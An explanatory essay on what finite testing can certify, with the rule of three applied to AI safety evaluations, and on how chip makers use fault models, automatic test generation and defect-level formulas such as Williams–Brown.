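# Whether sampled tests can certify AI systems against classes of errors, and when formal verification is needed

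## What it would mean for tests to certify a system

Testing a system means running it on some inputs and checking whether the outputs are acceptable. Certifying it means vouching for its behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried. Certification is an established process in aviation and car making, where a manufacturer has to show an authority, such as the European Aviation Safety Agency, that a product meets high-level requirements before it goes into use (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*). For artificial intelligence, the evidence so far comes mostly from tests. The major AI laboratories publish safety evaluations before they release a model, and regulators have begun to treat such results as their main empirical basis for oversight, according to Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Computer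 scientists developed much of the theory of what a finite number of tests can establish, and when a mathematical proof is needed, before modern AI.

### Basic terms

A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. For a multiplication circuit, the specification is that the output must equal the product of the two inputs. An error is an output that breaks the specification. An error class is a set of ways in which the system could be wrong, such as "the product is wrong for some pair of negative numbers". Anyone who claims to have certified a system is claiming to have ruled out some error class, even if they don't name it. Software engineers also distinguish an error from its cause. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) uses "fault" for the defect inside the program and "error" for the defect in its output. A program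 can contain a fault for years without producing an error if no input causes the faulty code to run.

A test consists of one input and a judgement of the resulting output, made by a test oracle. A second, trusted multiplier can serve as the oracle for a multiplier. Most systems have no such reference, and *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the human tester as the last resort when no automatic oracle is adequate. The problem is worse for learned systems. Their behaviour comes from training data, so testers often have no expected value to compare an output with, as *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) notes. Calculations based on test results usually assume a perfect oracle. If the oracle misses some kind of harmful answer, every such answer counts as a pass, and running more tests with the same oracle will not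 reveal the error.

A black-box test uses only the system's inputs and outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also inspect a program's source code or a neural network's weights and internal activity. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a mathematical description of the system meets a specification on every input in a stated set. A computer usually finds or checks the proof.

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights and constants. A language model is a large neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software produces an answer by repeatedly picking a piece and appending it to the text.

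### Agreement on finitely many inputs

Suppose a tester has tried a black box on N inputs and every output matched the correct function f. Another function g, which equals f on those N inputs and f + 1 on all others, would pass the same tests but be wrong on every untested input. The tester therefore can't determine from the recorded outputs whether the box computes f or g. Choosing the tests more cleverly doesn't help, because one can construct such a g for any finite set of tests.

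The rival function can be an ordinary polynomial. Suppose the correct function is x² and the tests are x = 0, 1 and 2. The function x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2) agrees with it on all three tests, but at x = 3 it gives 15 instead of 9.

The claim that nobody would build g is an assumption about programmers, which the tests did not establish. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) founded a testing method on roughly this claim. It assumes that a competent programmer wrote the program, so that it is either correct or close to a program that is. This is reasonable for a lot of software, but it fails when someone hides a secret password in a login program, which is very nearly building g on purpose. For a neural network, it is hard even to say what the assumption would mean, since no programmer wrote the weights.

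The other way to certify a system is to try every input. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that this proves correctness when a function has finitely many inputs. A circuit that adds two 4-bit numbers has 256 possible input pairs, and a tester can run all of them in an instant. Two 64-bit numbers, an ordinary size on present computers, allow 2^128 pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A billion machines, each checking a billion pairs a second, would need about 11 trillion years to check them all.

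In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra did the same calculation for a real machine, a computer at the university in Eindhoven with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such products, and computing them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra adds that the multiplier will carry out practically none of these multiplications in its lifetime, and that we insist all of them be right only because we don't know in advance which few will come up. This explains why people want a certificate covering every input, and suggests that a weaker one might be enough for someone who knew roughly which inputs to expect.

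Dijkstra concluded that one cannot convincingly demonstrate a mechanism's correctness without taking its internal structure into account. In the *Notes*, his famous remark that program testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence" is a corollary of this argument. The remark is about sampling a program's behaviour while ignoring its structure, though out of context it sounds like a verdict on every kind of testing.

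Five years later, in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart proved what looks like the opposite, that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Their proof concerns criteria, which are rules for when a test set counts as thorough. A criterion is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one test set that meets the criterion reveals it. A criterion is reliable if all the test sets that meet it give the same verdict. If a criterion is both valid and reliable and one test set that meets it passes, then by reliability all the others would pass too, and by validity the program has no errors.

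It is hard to show that a criterion has both properties when the program's errors are still unknown. Zhu and colleagues cite Howden's 1976 result that no computable criterion has both in general. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* (1985), Bougé treats a successful test of this kind as a proof in two parts, the mechanical part of running the tests and the part of showing that the criterion deserves trust. The theorem is therefore compatible with Dijkstra's remark, since tests can complete a proof but something besides the tests has to supply the rest of it.

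### The chance of hitting an error at random

Without a proof, a tester can still work out the odds of having missed something. Let the detection probability p be the chance that one randomly drawn test reveals a given error. One test misses the error with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, N of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, and so the chance that at least one of them hits is

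1 − (1 − p)^N.

To have at least a 95% chance of catching the error, the tester needs (1 − p)^N to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so the minimum N is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For p = 1 in 100, the rule gives 300 tests and the exact formula gives 299. A hundred tests would catch such an error only 63% of the time. For p = 1 in a million, the tester needs about 3 million tests. Running only 299 would catch this rarer error with a probability of about 0.03%, so a clean result would be almost no evidence that the error is absent. The table applies the formula to a range of errors. Its last column uses 520 tests because that is the size of AdvBench, a widely cited set of prompts for testing whether language models give harmful answers.

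| Detection probability p | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence | Chance that 520 random tests all miss the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 99.95% |

The rule also works in reverse. After N tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Doctors have used the rule this way for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report no deaths or complications in a series of operations. A surgeon with 60 clean operations can rule out only complication rates above roughly 5%. Current work on AI evaluation uses the same numbers. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 as the numbers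 of clean trials needed to bound a failure rate below 10%, 1% and 0.1%. For 520 prompts without a harmful answer, Kaur calculates an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174.

The 95% means that a system with a true rate above the bound would pass every test less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound, which would depend on what one believed before testing.

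The value of p depends on how the tester draws the inputs as well as on the error. For example, a calendar program might fail only on 29 February. If the tester draws dates uniformly from a four-year cycle, p is 1 in 1,461, and about 4,400 tests will probably expose the error. If all the test dates fall in 2025, p is zero and no number of tests will expose it. Tests may also not be independent. Ten rewordings of one prompt usually provide less evidence than ten independent tests, because a model that handles one of them well will tend to handle the others well too.

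### Assumptions that turn tests into a certificate

*A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications* (Bernot, 1992) gives a way to keep track of testers' assumptions. A set of tests can be interpreted only together with an oracle and a set of hypotheses about the program. The tester should choose all three so that the hypotheses, together with success on the tests, are equivalent to correctness. Stronger hypotheses allow smaller test sets. A tester who assumes almost nothing about the program has to try every input, while one who assumes that the program is correct needs no tests. Useful testing is somewhere in between. If the oracle was sound and a program that passed later turns out to be wrong, at least one hypothesis was false.

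Proofs also depend on hypotheses. Bernot remarks that more than half of the factorial programs that people have proved correct accept negative numbers and then loop forever. The people who wrote the proofs assumed, without saying so, that the input would never be negative.

Four kinds of hypothesis do most of the work in practice:

- A closed list of faults. If the system is broken, it is broken in one of the ways on an explicit list, the fault model. Chip makers, for example, often assume a single wire stuck at 0 or 1 and choose inputs that expose every such fault.
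- A restricted kind of system. The system belongs to a family so limited that a few outputs single out one member, as two points fix a straight line. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) contains a proof that finitely many tests can settle whether two programs are equivalent, provided that both belong to a known finite set.
- A known use distribution. The tester draws inputs with the same probabilities with which they occur in real use. Without some link of this sort, as Kaur shows, a clean test result puts no limit whatever on the failure rate in use.
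- Smooth behaviour between tested points. The output cannot change faster than some known rate, so a correct output with a margin to spare settles the matter for a whole region around the tested input.

These assumptions support two kinds of certificate. A closed list, a restricted kind of system or a smoothness limit can support a certificate for every input in a stated set. If the assumption holds and the right tests pass, the error class is absent from that set. A use distribution supports a statistical guarantee, which bounds the error rate at a stated level of confidence. Huang and colleagues similarly divide guarantees for neural networks into Boolean ones, where the method either confirms a property or produces a counterexample, and statistical ones, which have a numerical tolerance for error.

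Suppose a system answers a billion queries a day and is certified to fail on fewer than one in a million. It could still give almost a thousand wrong answers every day, and the certificate doesn't show which queries will fail. The bound also stops applying once somebody deliberately searches for inputs that fail, because inputs no longer arrive with the probabilities on which it is based. A bound like this is probably enough for a program that suggests the next word in an email. It is of little use for the login program with its secret password, because the attacker already knows the one input that matters.

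## How chip testing guarantees detection of a listed set of faults

In 1961 an IBM 7090 computer took 2.12 minutes to find four test inputs for a circuit that checks whether the number of 1s among eight bits is odd or even. The results of those four tests show whether the circuit has any one of 102 listed failures, according to *Techniques for the diagnosis of switching circuit failures* (Galey, Norby and Roth, 1961). Eight bits can take 256 values, so a manufacturer who trusted the list could skip the other 252. Chip makers still test against lists of faults, though the lists are now far longer.

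### The single stuck-at model

A digital chip is a network of logic gates joined by wires that carry 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a two-input XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one input is. Manufacturing can damage this network in many physical ways, but the single stuck-at model assumes that every defective chip behaves exactly like the design, except that one wire always carries 0 or always carries 1. A circuit with n lines (wires) therefore has 2n faults on its list. Where a wire forks, each branch counts as a separate line because it can fail independently, as Larrabee (1990) explains in *Efficient Generation of Test Patterns Using Boolean Satisfiability*.

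Let f be the function that the good circuit computes, and g the function that it computes with a particular fault. An input x detects that fault if f(x) ≠ g(x). A test set is complete for a list of faults if it contains at least one detecting input for each of them. If we assume that a chip has either no fault or exactly one fault from the list, then a chip that passes a complete test set has no fault and gives the correct output for every input, including those outside the test set.

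The tester gets the expected outputs by simulating the design. The tests therefore check whether a manufactured chip matches its design, and they can't reveal a mistake in the design itself. The Pentium processor of 1994 had such a mistake. A lookup table in its division hardware lacked some entries, which cost Intel an estimated $500 million, according to *Lifetime Validation of Digital Systems via Fault Modeling and Test Generation* (Al-Asaad, 1998). A chip that reproduced the incomplete table perfectly would have passed its manufacturing tests. Engineers check the design by other means, including formal verification. *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* (2025) places formal verification before a design goes to the factory and generated tests after the chips come back.

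A small circuit shows the method. It has inputs a, b and c and computes z = (a AND b) OR c. The wire between the two gates, d, carries a AND b. Each of the five lines (a, b, c, d and z) can be stuck at 0 or 1, so the circuit has ten single stuck-at faults. Four test inputs, abc = 110, 010, 100 and 001, detect all ten.

| Fault | What the circuit then computes | Output on 110 | on 010 | on 100 | on 001 | Detected by |
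|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (a AND b) OR c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| a stuck at 0 | c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 110 |
| a stuck at 1 | b OR c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 010 |
| b stuck at 0 | c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 110 |
| b stuck at 1 | a OR c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| c stuck at 0 | a AND b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 001 |
| c stuck at 1 | always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 010, 100 |
| d stuck at 0 | c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 110 |
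| d stuck at 1 | always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 010, 100 |
| z stuck at 0 | always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 110, 001 |
| z stuck at 1 | always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 010, 100 |

No smaller set would detect every listed fault. Only 110 detects input a stuck at 0, only 010 detects input a stuck at 1, and only 100 detects input b stuck at 1. None of these three tests detects input c stuck at 0, so a fourth is needed.

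The model assumes that only one line fails. If several can fail at once, each of the five lines is sound, stuck at 0 or stuck at 1, which gives 3^5 − 1 = 242 faulty circuits. The same four tests happen to catch all 242. In larger circuits one fault can hide another, so tests that catch every fault that occurs alone may miss some combinations.

### Errors outside the list

Suppose an XOR gate replaces the OR gate. The two gates differ only when both inputs are 1, which here means a = b = c = 1. The altered circuit is therefore wrong on 111, but it gives the right answer on 110, 010, 100 and 001, which form a complete test set for stuck-at faults.

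The circuit would also pass all four tests if an XNOR gate replaced the AND gate. An XNOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal, and the resulting circuit is wrong only on the input 000.

The guarantee depends on limiting the possible faults to those on the list. There are 2^8 = 256 possible functions of three binary inputs. Four tests check the output for four of the eight input combinations and leave the other four unchecked, so 2^4 = 16 functions pass, and 15 of them are wrong. The ten stuck-at faults produce only six different wrong functions, and the tests detect all six.

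Wrong gates are a realistic error, though designers make them more often than factories do. Al-Asaad measured how well tests for stuck-at faults catch them. On c17, a tiny benchmark circuit, five tests detected every stuck-at fault but only 80% of gate substitutions and 57.5% of errors in which a gate lacked one of its inputs. Five tests chosen for gate substitutions detected all of them. On six other circuits, the stuck-at tests caught between 88% and 98% of the substitutions. Some of the missed substitutions were harmless. In one comparator circuit, the tests missed 11.6% of substitutions, none of which changed the circuit's function.

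A stuck-at test set often catches errors that are not on the list, but the engineer has to extend the list to guarantee catching them. In the small circuit, adding 111 and 000 to the four tests catches the replacement of either gate by any other two-input gate. The test set then uses six of the eight possible inputs, so it saves little over testing them all. Al-Asaad accepts that a system that passes is still correct only with respect to the errors in the model.

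Chip makers also use other fault models, such as the bridging fault, an accidental connection between two wires. Depending on the technology, both wires may then carry the AND of the two intended signals, or the OR. If a and c touch in the small circuit and both take the value a AND c, the output becomes a AND c, and the test 110 exposes the fault. The list of possible bridging faults is much longer than the list of stuck-at faults, since a circuit with a million wires has about 500 billion pairs of wires, so engineers usually consider only wires that lie next to each other on the chip.

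A delay fault makes a signal arrive late, though its final value is right. Detecting one takes two inputs in quick succession. For example, the tester applies 010, switches to 110 and reads the output one clock tick later. A sound circuit's output has changed from 0 to 1 by then, while a slow circuit's output is still 0. If the tester waited long enough before reading, both outputs would be 1 and the test would miss the fault. In some delay models, the fault list covers every path through the circuit, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of wires. How well any of these lists matches the defects that factories produce is an empirical question.

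### Generating the tests

For a large chip, software has to find the tests. Engineers call this automatic test pattern generation, or ATPG. Take the fault "d stuck at 0" in the small circuit. A program can find a test for it in three steps:

1. Activate the fault. The wire must carry the opposite of its stuck value in a good circuit, so d has to be 1. The good circuit then has 1 on this wire and the faulty one has 0, written 1/0.
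2. Propagate the difference to an output. The wire d feeds an OR gate, and if c were 1 the gate would output 1 in either case. So c has to be 0.
3. Justify the values. The program needs circuit inputs that produce the values it has assumed. To get d = 1, it sets a = b = 1.

The result is 110, the input that the table gives for this fault.

The program needs no trial and error for this circuit, but it can need some when a signal splits and its branches meet again. Consider a selector with inputs s, p and q, which outputs p when s = 1 and q when s = 0. To test for s stuck at 0, the program sets s = 1, so the good circuit outputs p and the faulty one outputs q. If the program first tries p = q = 1, both circuits output 1, because the effects of the fault along the two branches cancel out. The program then has to backtrack, or undo its latest choice and try another. It sets q = 0, which makes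 the outputs differ, so the test is s = 1, p = 1, q = 0.

J. Paul Roth of IBM published the first systematic method of this kind, the D-algorithm, in 1966. It is named after his symbol D for a wire that carries 1 in the good circuit and 0 in the faulty one, which lets the program follow both circuits at once. A year later, *Programmed Algorithms to Compute Tests to Detect and Distinguish Between Failures* (Roth, Bouricius and Schneider, 1967) presented an improved version, along with a second program that finds every failure a given test detects. The second program saves a lot of work. For example, the test 110 was meant for d stuck at 0, but it also detects a, b and z stuck at 0, so the generator can cross all four off the list.

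The D-algorithm assigns values to wires inside the circuit, and it may take a long search to establish that no input could produce them together. Goel (1981), in *An Implicit Enumeration Algorithm to Generate Tests for Combinational Logic Circuits*, showed that this made it ineffective for error-correcting circuits. Goel proposed PODEM (path-oriented decision making), which chooses values only at the circuit's inputs and computes the rest by simulation, so the internal values are always consistent. It backtracks, abandoning a partial choice of inputs, as soon as the fault's effect can no longer reach an output. PODEM is complete, meaning that it will find a test if one exists, given enough time. Fujiwara and Shimono (1983), in *On the Acceleration of Test Generation Algorithms*, reduced the backtracking further with FAN, which works out as many forced values as it can before making a choice.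 *ATPG*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, estimates that PODEM is 7 times as fast as the D-algorithm, FAN 23 times, and a program from 1997 about 25,000 times.

Larrabee took a different route and turned the whole question into a logical formula. The formula states that the good and the faulty circuit receive the same input and give different outputs. For d stuck at 0 it is

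[(a AND b) OR c] XOR c = 1,

which simplifies to a AND b AND (NOT c). The only solution is 110. For a real circuit, a general-purpose program called a satisfiability solver looks for values that make the formula true. Any solution is a test.

Both approaches are still in use. According to *DEFT* (2025), methods such as PODEM and FAN dominate in industry because they are fast on large circuits, while satisfiability methods do well on the hardest faults and on faults that no test can detect.

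### Faults that no test can detect

Larrabee gives an example of an undetectable fault. A circuit computes A AND B twice, with separate gates, and feeds both results into a third AND gate, so the output is still A AND B. Suppose the branch of B leading to the second gate is stuck at 1. To activate the fault, B must be 0. To carry its effect through the third gate, the first gate must output 1, which requires B to be 1. B cannot be both, and the effect has no other path to the output, so no test exists. The faulty circuit computes (A AND B) AND A, which equals A AND B, the same function as the fault-free circuit.

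Anyone can check a proposed test for a fault by simulating the good circuit and the faulty one on a single input. Showing that a fault is untestable requires a mathematical proof that the two circuits agree on every input. A program can prove this only by exhausting the possibilities or by reasoning about the circuit's structure. Some solvers write out the proof so that a separate program can check it. One of the solvers in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) does this for test-generation problems that have no solution.

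The same test-generation program can also verify a design. An engineer connects the outputs of an old and a new version of a circuit to an XOR gate, gives both versions the same inputs, and has the program search for a test that detects the fault "XOR output stuck at 0". Any such test must make the XOR output 1, so it is an input on which the two versions disagree. If the program proves that no such test exists, it has formally verified that the versions are equivalent on all inputs.

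Fault coverage is the number of detected faults divided by the number on the list, so untestable faults lower it even when the tests detect every other fault. NYCU's lecture slides *Combinational ATPG* distinguish it from fault efficiency, which leaves untestable faults out of the denominator. In one of Larrabee's ten benchmark circuits, the tests detected 95.08% of the faults and the program proved the remaining 4.92% untestable, so coverage was about 95% and efficiency was 100%. A tester who knew only the coverage couldn't tell whether the remaining faults were untestable or just hard to detect. A fault proved untestable can still affect a chip's speed or power use, or mask a second fault that a test would otherwise have found.

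### Why test generation is hard

In *Polynomially Complete Fault Detection Problems*, Ibarra and Sahni (1975) proved that deciding whether a single fault is detectable is a problem of the kind now called NP-complete. If a method could always solve it in polynomial time, meaning in at most some fixed power of the circuit's size, then the travelling salesman problem and many others could be solved in polynomial time too. Nobody has found such a method, and the known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

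Larrabee's version of the argument starts with a logical formula in which a number of conditions must all hold, each of the form "this or that or the other". The formula is turned into a circuit with an OR gate for each condition, and all the OR gates feed into one AND gate. A test for the fault "output stuck at 0" must make the output 1 in a working circuit, so it must satisfy every condition at once. A method that could always find such tests quickly could therefore quickly solve every formula of this type. Solving these formulas is a standard NP-complete problem.

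The theorem concerns the worst case, and the cases engineers meet are mostly easier. Larrabee's program found a test or a proof of untestability for every fault in the ten benchmark circuits, taking between 11 seconds and 11 minutes per circuit on 1990 hardware. It succeeded partly because 80% to 90% of the conditions in a formula derived from a circuit involve only two terms, and formulas made up entirely of such conditions are easy to solve. But with one of its shortcuts switched off, the program failed on 0.44% of the faults in one circuit, even when Larrabee let the solver run a thousand times as long as usual.

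The difficulty of fault detection also depends on the circuit's structure. Fujiwara and Toida (1982), in *The Complexity of Fault Detection Problems for Combinational Logic Circuits*, proved that the problem remains NP-complete for circuits with only three levels of AND and OR gates and no negation. It is easy for such circuits with two levels and for some large, common circuits, such as adders that pass carries along a chain, where the work grows in proportion to the adder's size.

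### Random and targeted tests

Random inputs are much easier to produce than targeted ones, but a targeted search can find faults that random inputs are likely to miss. For example, an AND gate with 32 inputs may have its output stuck at 0. A working gate outputs 1 only when all 32 inputs are 1, so exactly one combination of inputs reveals the fault. Anyone who can see the design can identify that combination immediately.

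For a tester who can't see inside the gate, finding the one input that exposes the fault is like guessing a 32-bit password. A random input has a 1 in 2^32 chance of being the right one, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. By the rule of three, the tester needs about 13 billion random inputs for a 95% chance of catching the fault. Trying every possible input once would take only 4.3 billion tests, because none would be repeated.

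The complete stuck-at test set for a 32-input AND gate has 33 tests. One sets every input to 1, and the other 32 each set a different input to 0 and the rest to 1. Together they detect all 66 faults on the gate's 33 lines. A few random tests would almost certainly detect only one of these faults, the output stuck at 1.

Knowing that the circuit contains a wide AND gate also lets the tester improve the random tests. If the tester makes each input 1 with probability 31/32 instead of 1/2, all 32 inputs are 1 in about 36% of draws, and seven draws give a 95% chance of exposing the output stuck at 0.

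Most faults in ordinary circuits are easier to detect than this. According to UMBC, random inputs typically detect 60% to 80% of the faults. Test generators therefore often start with random inputs, simulate which faults each one detects, and use a more computationally intensive search only for the rest. On a benchmark taken from the arithmetic unit of an AI accelerator chip, *DEFT* reports that the last 1% of the faults can require more than 71.8% of all test inputs.

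### Circuits built to be tested

Unlike most software testers, chip testers start from a design they already trust, and simulating it gives the exact expected output for every test, so the oracle problem hardly arises. They can also test for every fault on their list. Doubling the number of wires only doubles the number of stuck-at faults, whereas adding one input squares the number of functions the circuit could compute.

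The methods described so far apply to circuits without memory, where the output depends only on the present input. Real processors contain many thousands of memory cells, and a fault may become detectable only after a long sequence of inputs has put those cells into a particular state. During the 1960s and 1970s, engineers began to publish ways of changing the chips to avoid this problem. The usual solution is a scan chain, extra wiring that can link the memory cells into one long queue. In test mode, the tester shifts any desired values into the queue, runs the chip normally for one clock tick, then shifts the results out and compares them with the simulation. The memory cells then serve as ordinary inputs and outputs during testing, so the generator only has to handle logic without memory.

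Fujiwara and Toida showed that engineers can make any memoryless circuit easy to generate tests for by adding a few test points. UMBC puts the scan hardware at 5% to 20% of the chip's area, and the hardware also needs extra pins and slows the chip down. With scan, generated tests detect more than 98% of stuck-at faults, compared with 70% to 75% for the tests that designers typically write by hand.

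## How well fault coverage predicts real defects

Chip buyers care less about fault coverage than about the defect level, which is the share of chips passing the tests that are defective. Engineers usually state it in defective parts per million. To calculate it from fault coverage, they need to know what share of the factory's chips are defective before testing and how closely real defects resemble the faults on the list.

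### The Williams–Brown formula

In 1981 Williams and Brown published a formula for the defect level. It uses the yield Y, which is the fraction of manufactured chips that have no fault, and the fault coverage T. Tahoori (2010), in *Testing Digital Systems I*, derives it in a few steps. Suppose a chip has n possible faults, and each occurs with the same probability p, independently of the others. A chip is good if none of them occurs, so

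Y = (1 − p)^n.

The tests detect Tn of the n faults. A chip passes if it has none of those, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(Tn). Every good chip passes, so the share of good chips among those that pass is

(1 − p)^n / (1 − p)^(Tn) = (1 − p)^(n(1 − T)) = Y^(1 − T).

The remaining chips that pass are defective:

defect level = 1 − Y^(1 − T).

With no testing (T = 0), the factory ships every bad chip, so the defect level is 1 − Y. It falls to zero with full coverage.

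Suppose the yield is 80% and the buyer will accept 100 defective parts per million. If T is the fault coverage, 0.8^(1 − T) must be 0.9999, so 1 − T = ln 0.9999 / ln 0.8, or about 0.00045. The tests need 99.955% coverage, so on a chip with a million possible faults they may miss only about 450. *On Defect Level Estimation and the Clustering Effect* (de Sousa, 2000) works through the same example but misprints the answer as 99.55%, which would let through about 1,000 defective parts per million. The chapter describes test engineers who demanded 100% stuck-at coverage whatever the cost, and who felt completely safe once they had it.

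The table compares the formula with the results of a typical experiment, as given in a textbook chapter, MCADCafe's *Fault Simulation*.

| Stuck-at coverage | Defect level from the formula, yield 80% | Defect level in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.6% | 7% |
| 90% | 2.2% | 3% |
| 95% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 99% | 0.22% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 0.022% | 0.01% |

The textbook calls results like these the only justification for the stuck-at model, "but a good one". The formula gives the right order of magnitude, but no single yield Y fits all five rows. Solving each row for Y gives values between 74% and 90%.

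### Clustered and unequal faults

In 1991 Maxwell and Aitken found that the defect level in real manufacturing data fell steeply at first as coverage rose, then levelled off. The formula instead predicts a slow fall at first, then a faster one as coverage nears 100%.

One reason is that faults cluster. A speck of dust or a badly processed patch of silicon can cause several faults on one chip and none on its neighbours. Such a chip is easier to catch than one with a single fault, because the tests only have to detect one of its faults. If each fault has a 90% chance of detection, a chip with one fault escapes one time in ten, while a chip with five independent faults escapes one time in 100,000.

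Agrawal and colleagues had built this into a formula in 1982. They assumed that a faulty chip has one fault plus a random number of others, with an average of n faults in all. The fraction of manufactured chips that are faulty but pass is then

E = (1 − T)(1 − Y)e^(−(n − 1)T),

and the defect level is E / (Y + E). This fitted Maxwell and Aitken's data well. With a yield of 50%, a coverage of 50% and n = 5, it gives a defect level of 6%, compared with 29% from the Williams–Brown formula.

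Tahoori's lecture slides compare both formulas with data from the Motorola 6802 processor. Of about 18,500 chips that reached the logic test, about 12,000 passed a test set with 99.9% stuck-at coverage. The Williams–Brown formula predicts that 174 bad chips would have passed if coverage had been only 96.6%, and the experiment gave 103. The Agrawal formula predicts 217 for n = 1 and 84 for n = 2, so a value of about 1.8 would match. But n is hard to know in advance, and engineers usually choose it to fit the data. The count of 103 probably leaves out any bad chips that passed the full test set, since the experiment had no way to identify them.

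Seth and Agrawal proposed a more elaborate model in 1984, with separate parameters for the number of defects, how strongly they cluster and how many faults each one causes. De Sousa objects that many combinations of these parameters fit the same data equally well, and offers a model with one fewer parameter. In this model, clustering can relax the coverage requirement about tenfold. But that comparison holds the average number of faults fixed, and clustering then also raises the yield. If the yield stays at 80% and clustering is as strong as in de Sousa's example, the required coverage falls from 99.955% to about 99.88%.

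Some faults are also more likely than others. Suppose a test set misses 10 of 1,000 listed faults, but those 10 cause a tenth of all real failures. Its coverage is 99% by count but 90% when each fault is weighted by its probability. At a yield of 80%, the Williams–Brown formula gives a defect level of 0.22% for 99% coverage and 2.2% for 90%. This suggests one answer to the question in Maxwell and Aitken's subtitle, "When is 80% Better than 90%?" A test set with 80% coverage by count can be better than one with 90% if it catches likelier faults.

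### Defects outside the stuck-at list

All of these formulas give a defect level of zero at full coverage, because they assume that every defect behaves like some fault on the list. The stuck-open fault is a well-studied exception. In most chips, each logic gate has some transistors that pull its output up to 1 and others that pull it down to 0. If a break disconnects one of these transistors, nothing drives the output for certain inputs, and the output holds its previous value for a while.

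*CMOS IC Stuck-Open Faults* (Soden, Treece and colleagues, 1988) gives the example of a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both its inputs, A and B, are 0. Suppose the transistor that should pull the output down to 0 when A = 1 is disconnected. A tester who applies the inputs AB = 00, 01, 10 and 11 in that order sees nothing wrong, because 01 sets the output to 0 and it stays at 0, the correct value, when 10 follows. The fault shows up only if 10 comes directly after 00, because the output then stays at 1. Trying every input is therefore not enough, even for a gate with two inputs, because the break makes the output depend on earlier inputs as well as the current one.

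Soden and colleagues also report a 1987 experiment by Woodhall and others on 4,552 chips. Each chip had 616 places where a stuck-open fault could occur, and the experimenters applied complete test sets for both stuck-at and stuck-open faults. They found stuck-open faults on 44 chips. The stuck-at tests, which had 100% coverage, caught 40 of these and missed the other four. Four in 4,552 is about 880 per million, but Soden and colleagues give the escape rate as 1,210 per million, which would make sense if only about 3,300 chips had passed. A manufacturing problem in the batch may have made stuck-open faults unusually common.

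The stuck-at tests did well considering that they weren't designed for this fault. One way to improve them is to detect each stuck-at fault several times, with different inputs. Each additional test puts the rest of the circuit in a different state, and a real defect may cause an error only in one of those states.

Detecting each fault several times can catch more defects, as the circuit z = (a AND b) OR c from the previous section shows. Its four tests miss an XNOR gate in place of the AND gate, which gives a wrong output only on 000. If the tester requires three detections of every fault, or as many as exist when there are fewer, the set grows to seven inputs. It must include 000, because only 000, 010 and 100 detect c stuck at 1, so it catches the XNOR gate. It still misses an XOR gate in place of the OR gate, which gives a wrong output only on 111, the one input left out.

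Edward McCluskey's group at Stanford University designed two experimental chips, Murphy and ELF35, to compare test methods on real defects. Some defective chips passed test sets with 100% stuck-at coverage, and fewer passed when the tests detected each fault several times.

Another way is to extend the list of faults. Designers assemble chips from a library of small standard circuits called cells, and the stuck-at model covers only faults at a cell's inputs and outputs. In the cell-aware method, software simulates the electrical effects of possible short circuits inside each cell and records which inputs to the cell would reveal them. The test generator then tries to produce those inputs on the full chip. In EEJournal's *Cell-Aware Fault Models for IC Production Test Outperform Gate-Exhaustive Fault Models*, engineers from Mentor Graphics and NXP report that stuck-at tests are guaranteed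 to be sufficient for only about half of the cells in a modern library.

The developers of cell-aware testing estimate that it raises defect coverage by about 1.2% and prevents 400 escapes per million on a mid-sized chip with a yield of 90%. The Williams–Brown formula predicts about 1,260 fewer escapes per million for the same gain in coverage, so the developers' estimate depends heavily on the model behind it. Applying every possible input to every cell would need about four times as many tests, which they consider too expensive for a production line.

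### Chips that pass and still compute wrong results

In 2021 Facebook and Google reported that some processors in their data centres were making arithmetic errors without warning, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. The manufacturers' tests had not detected these errors. Facebook's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* describes an application that lost rows from a database. One processor had computed 1.1^53 as 0 instead of about 156. *Cores that don't count*, by Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google, reports a few such faulty cores per several thousand machines.

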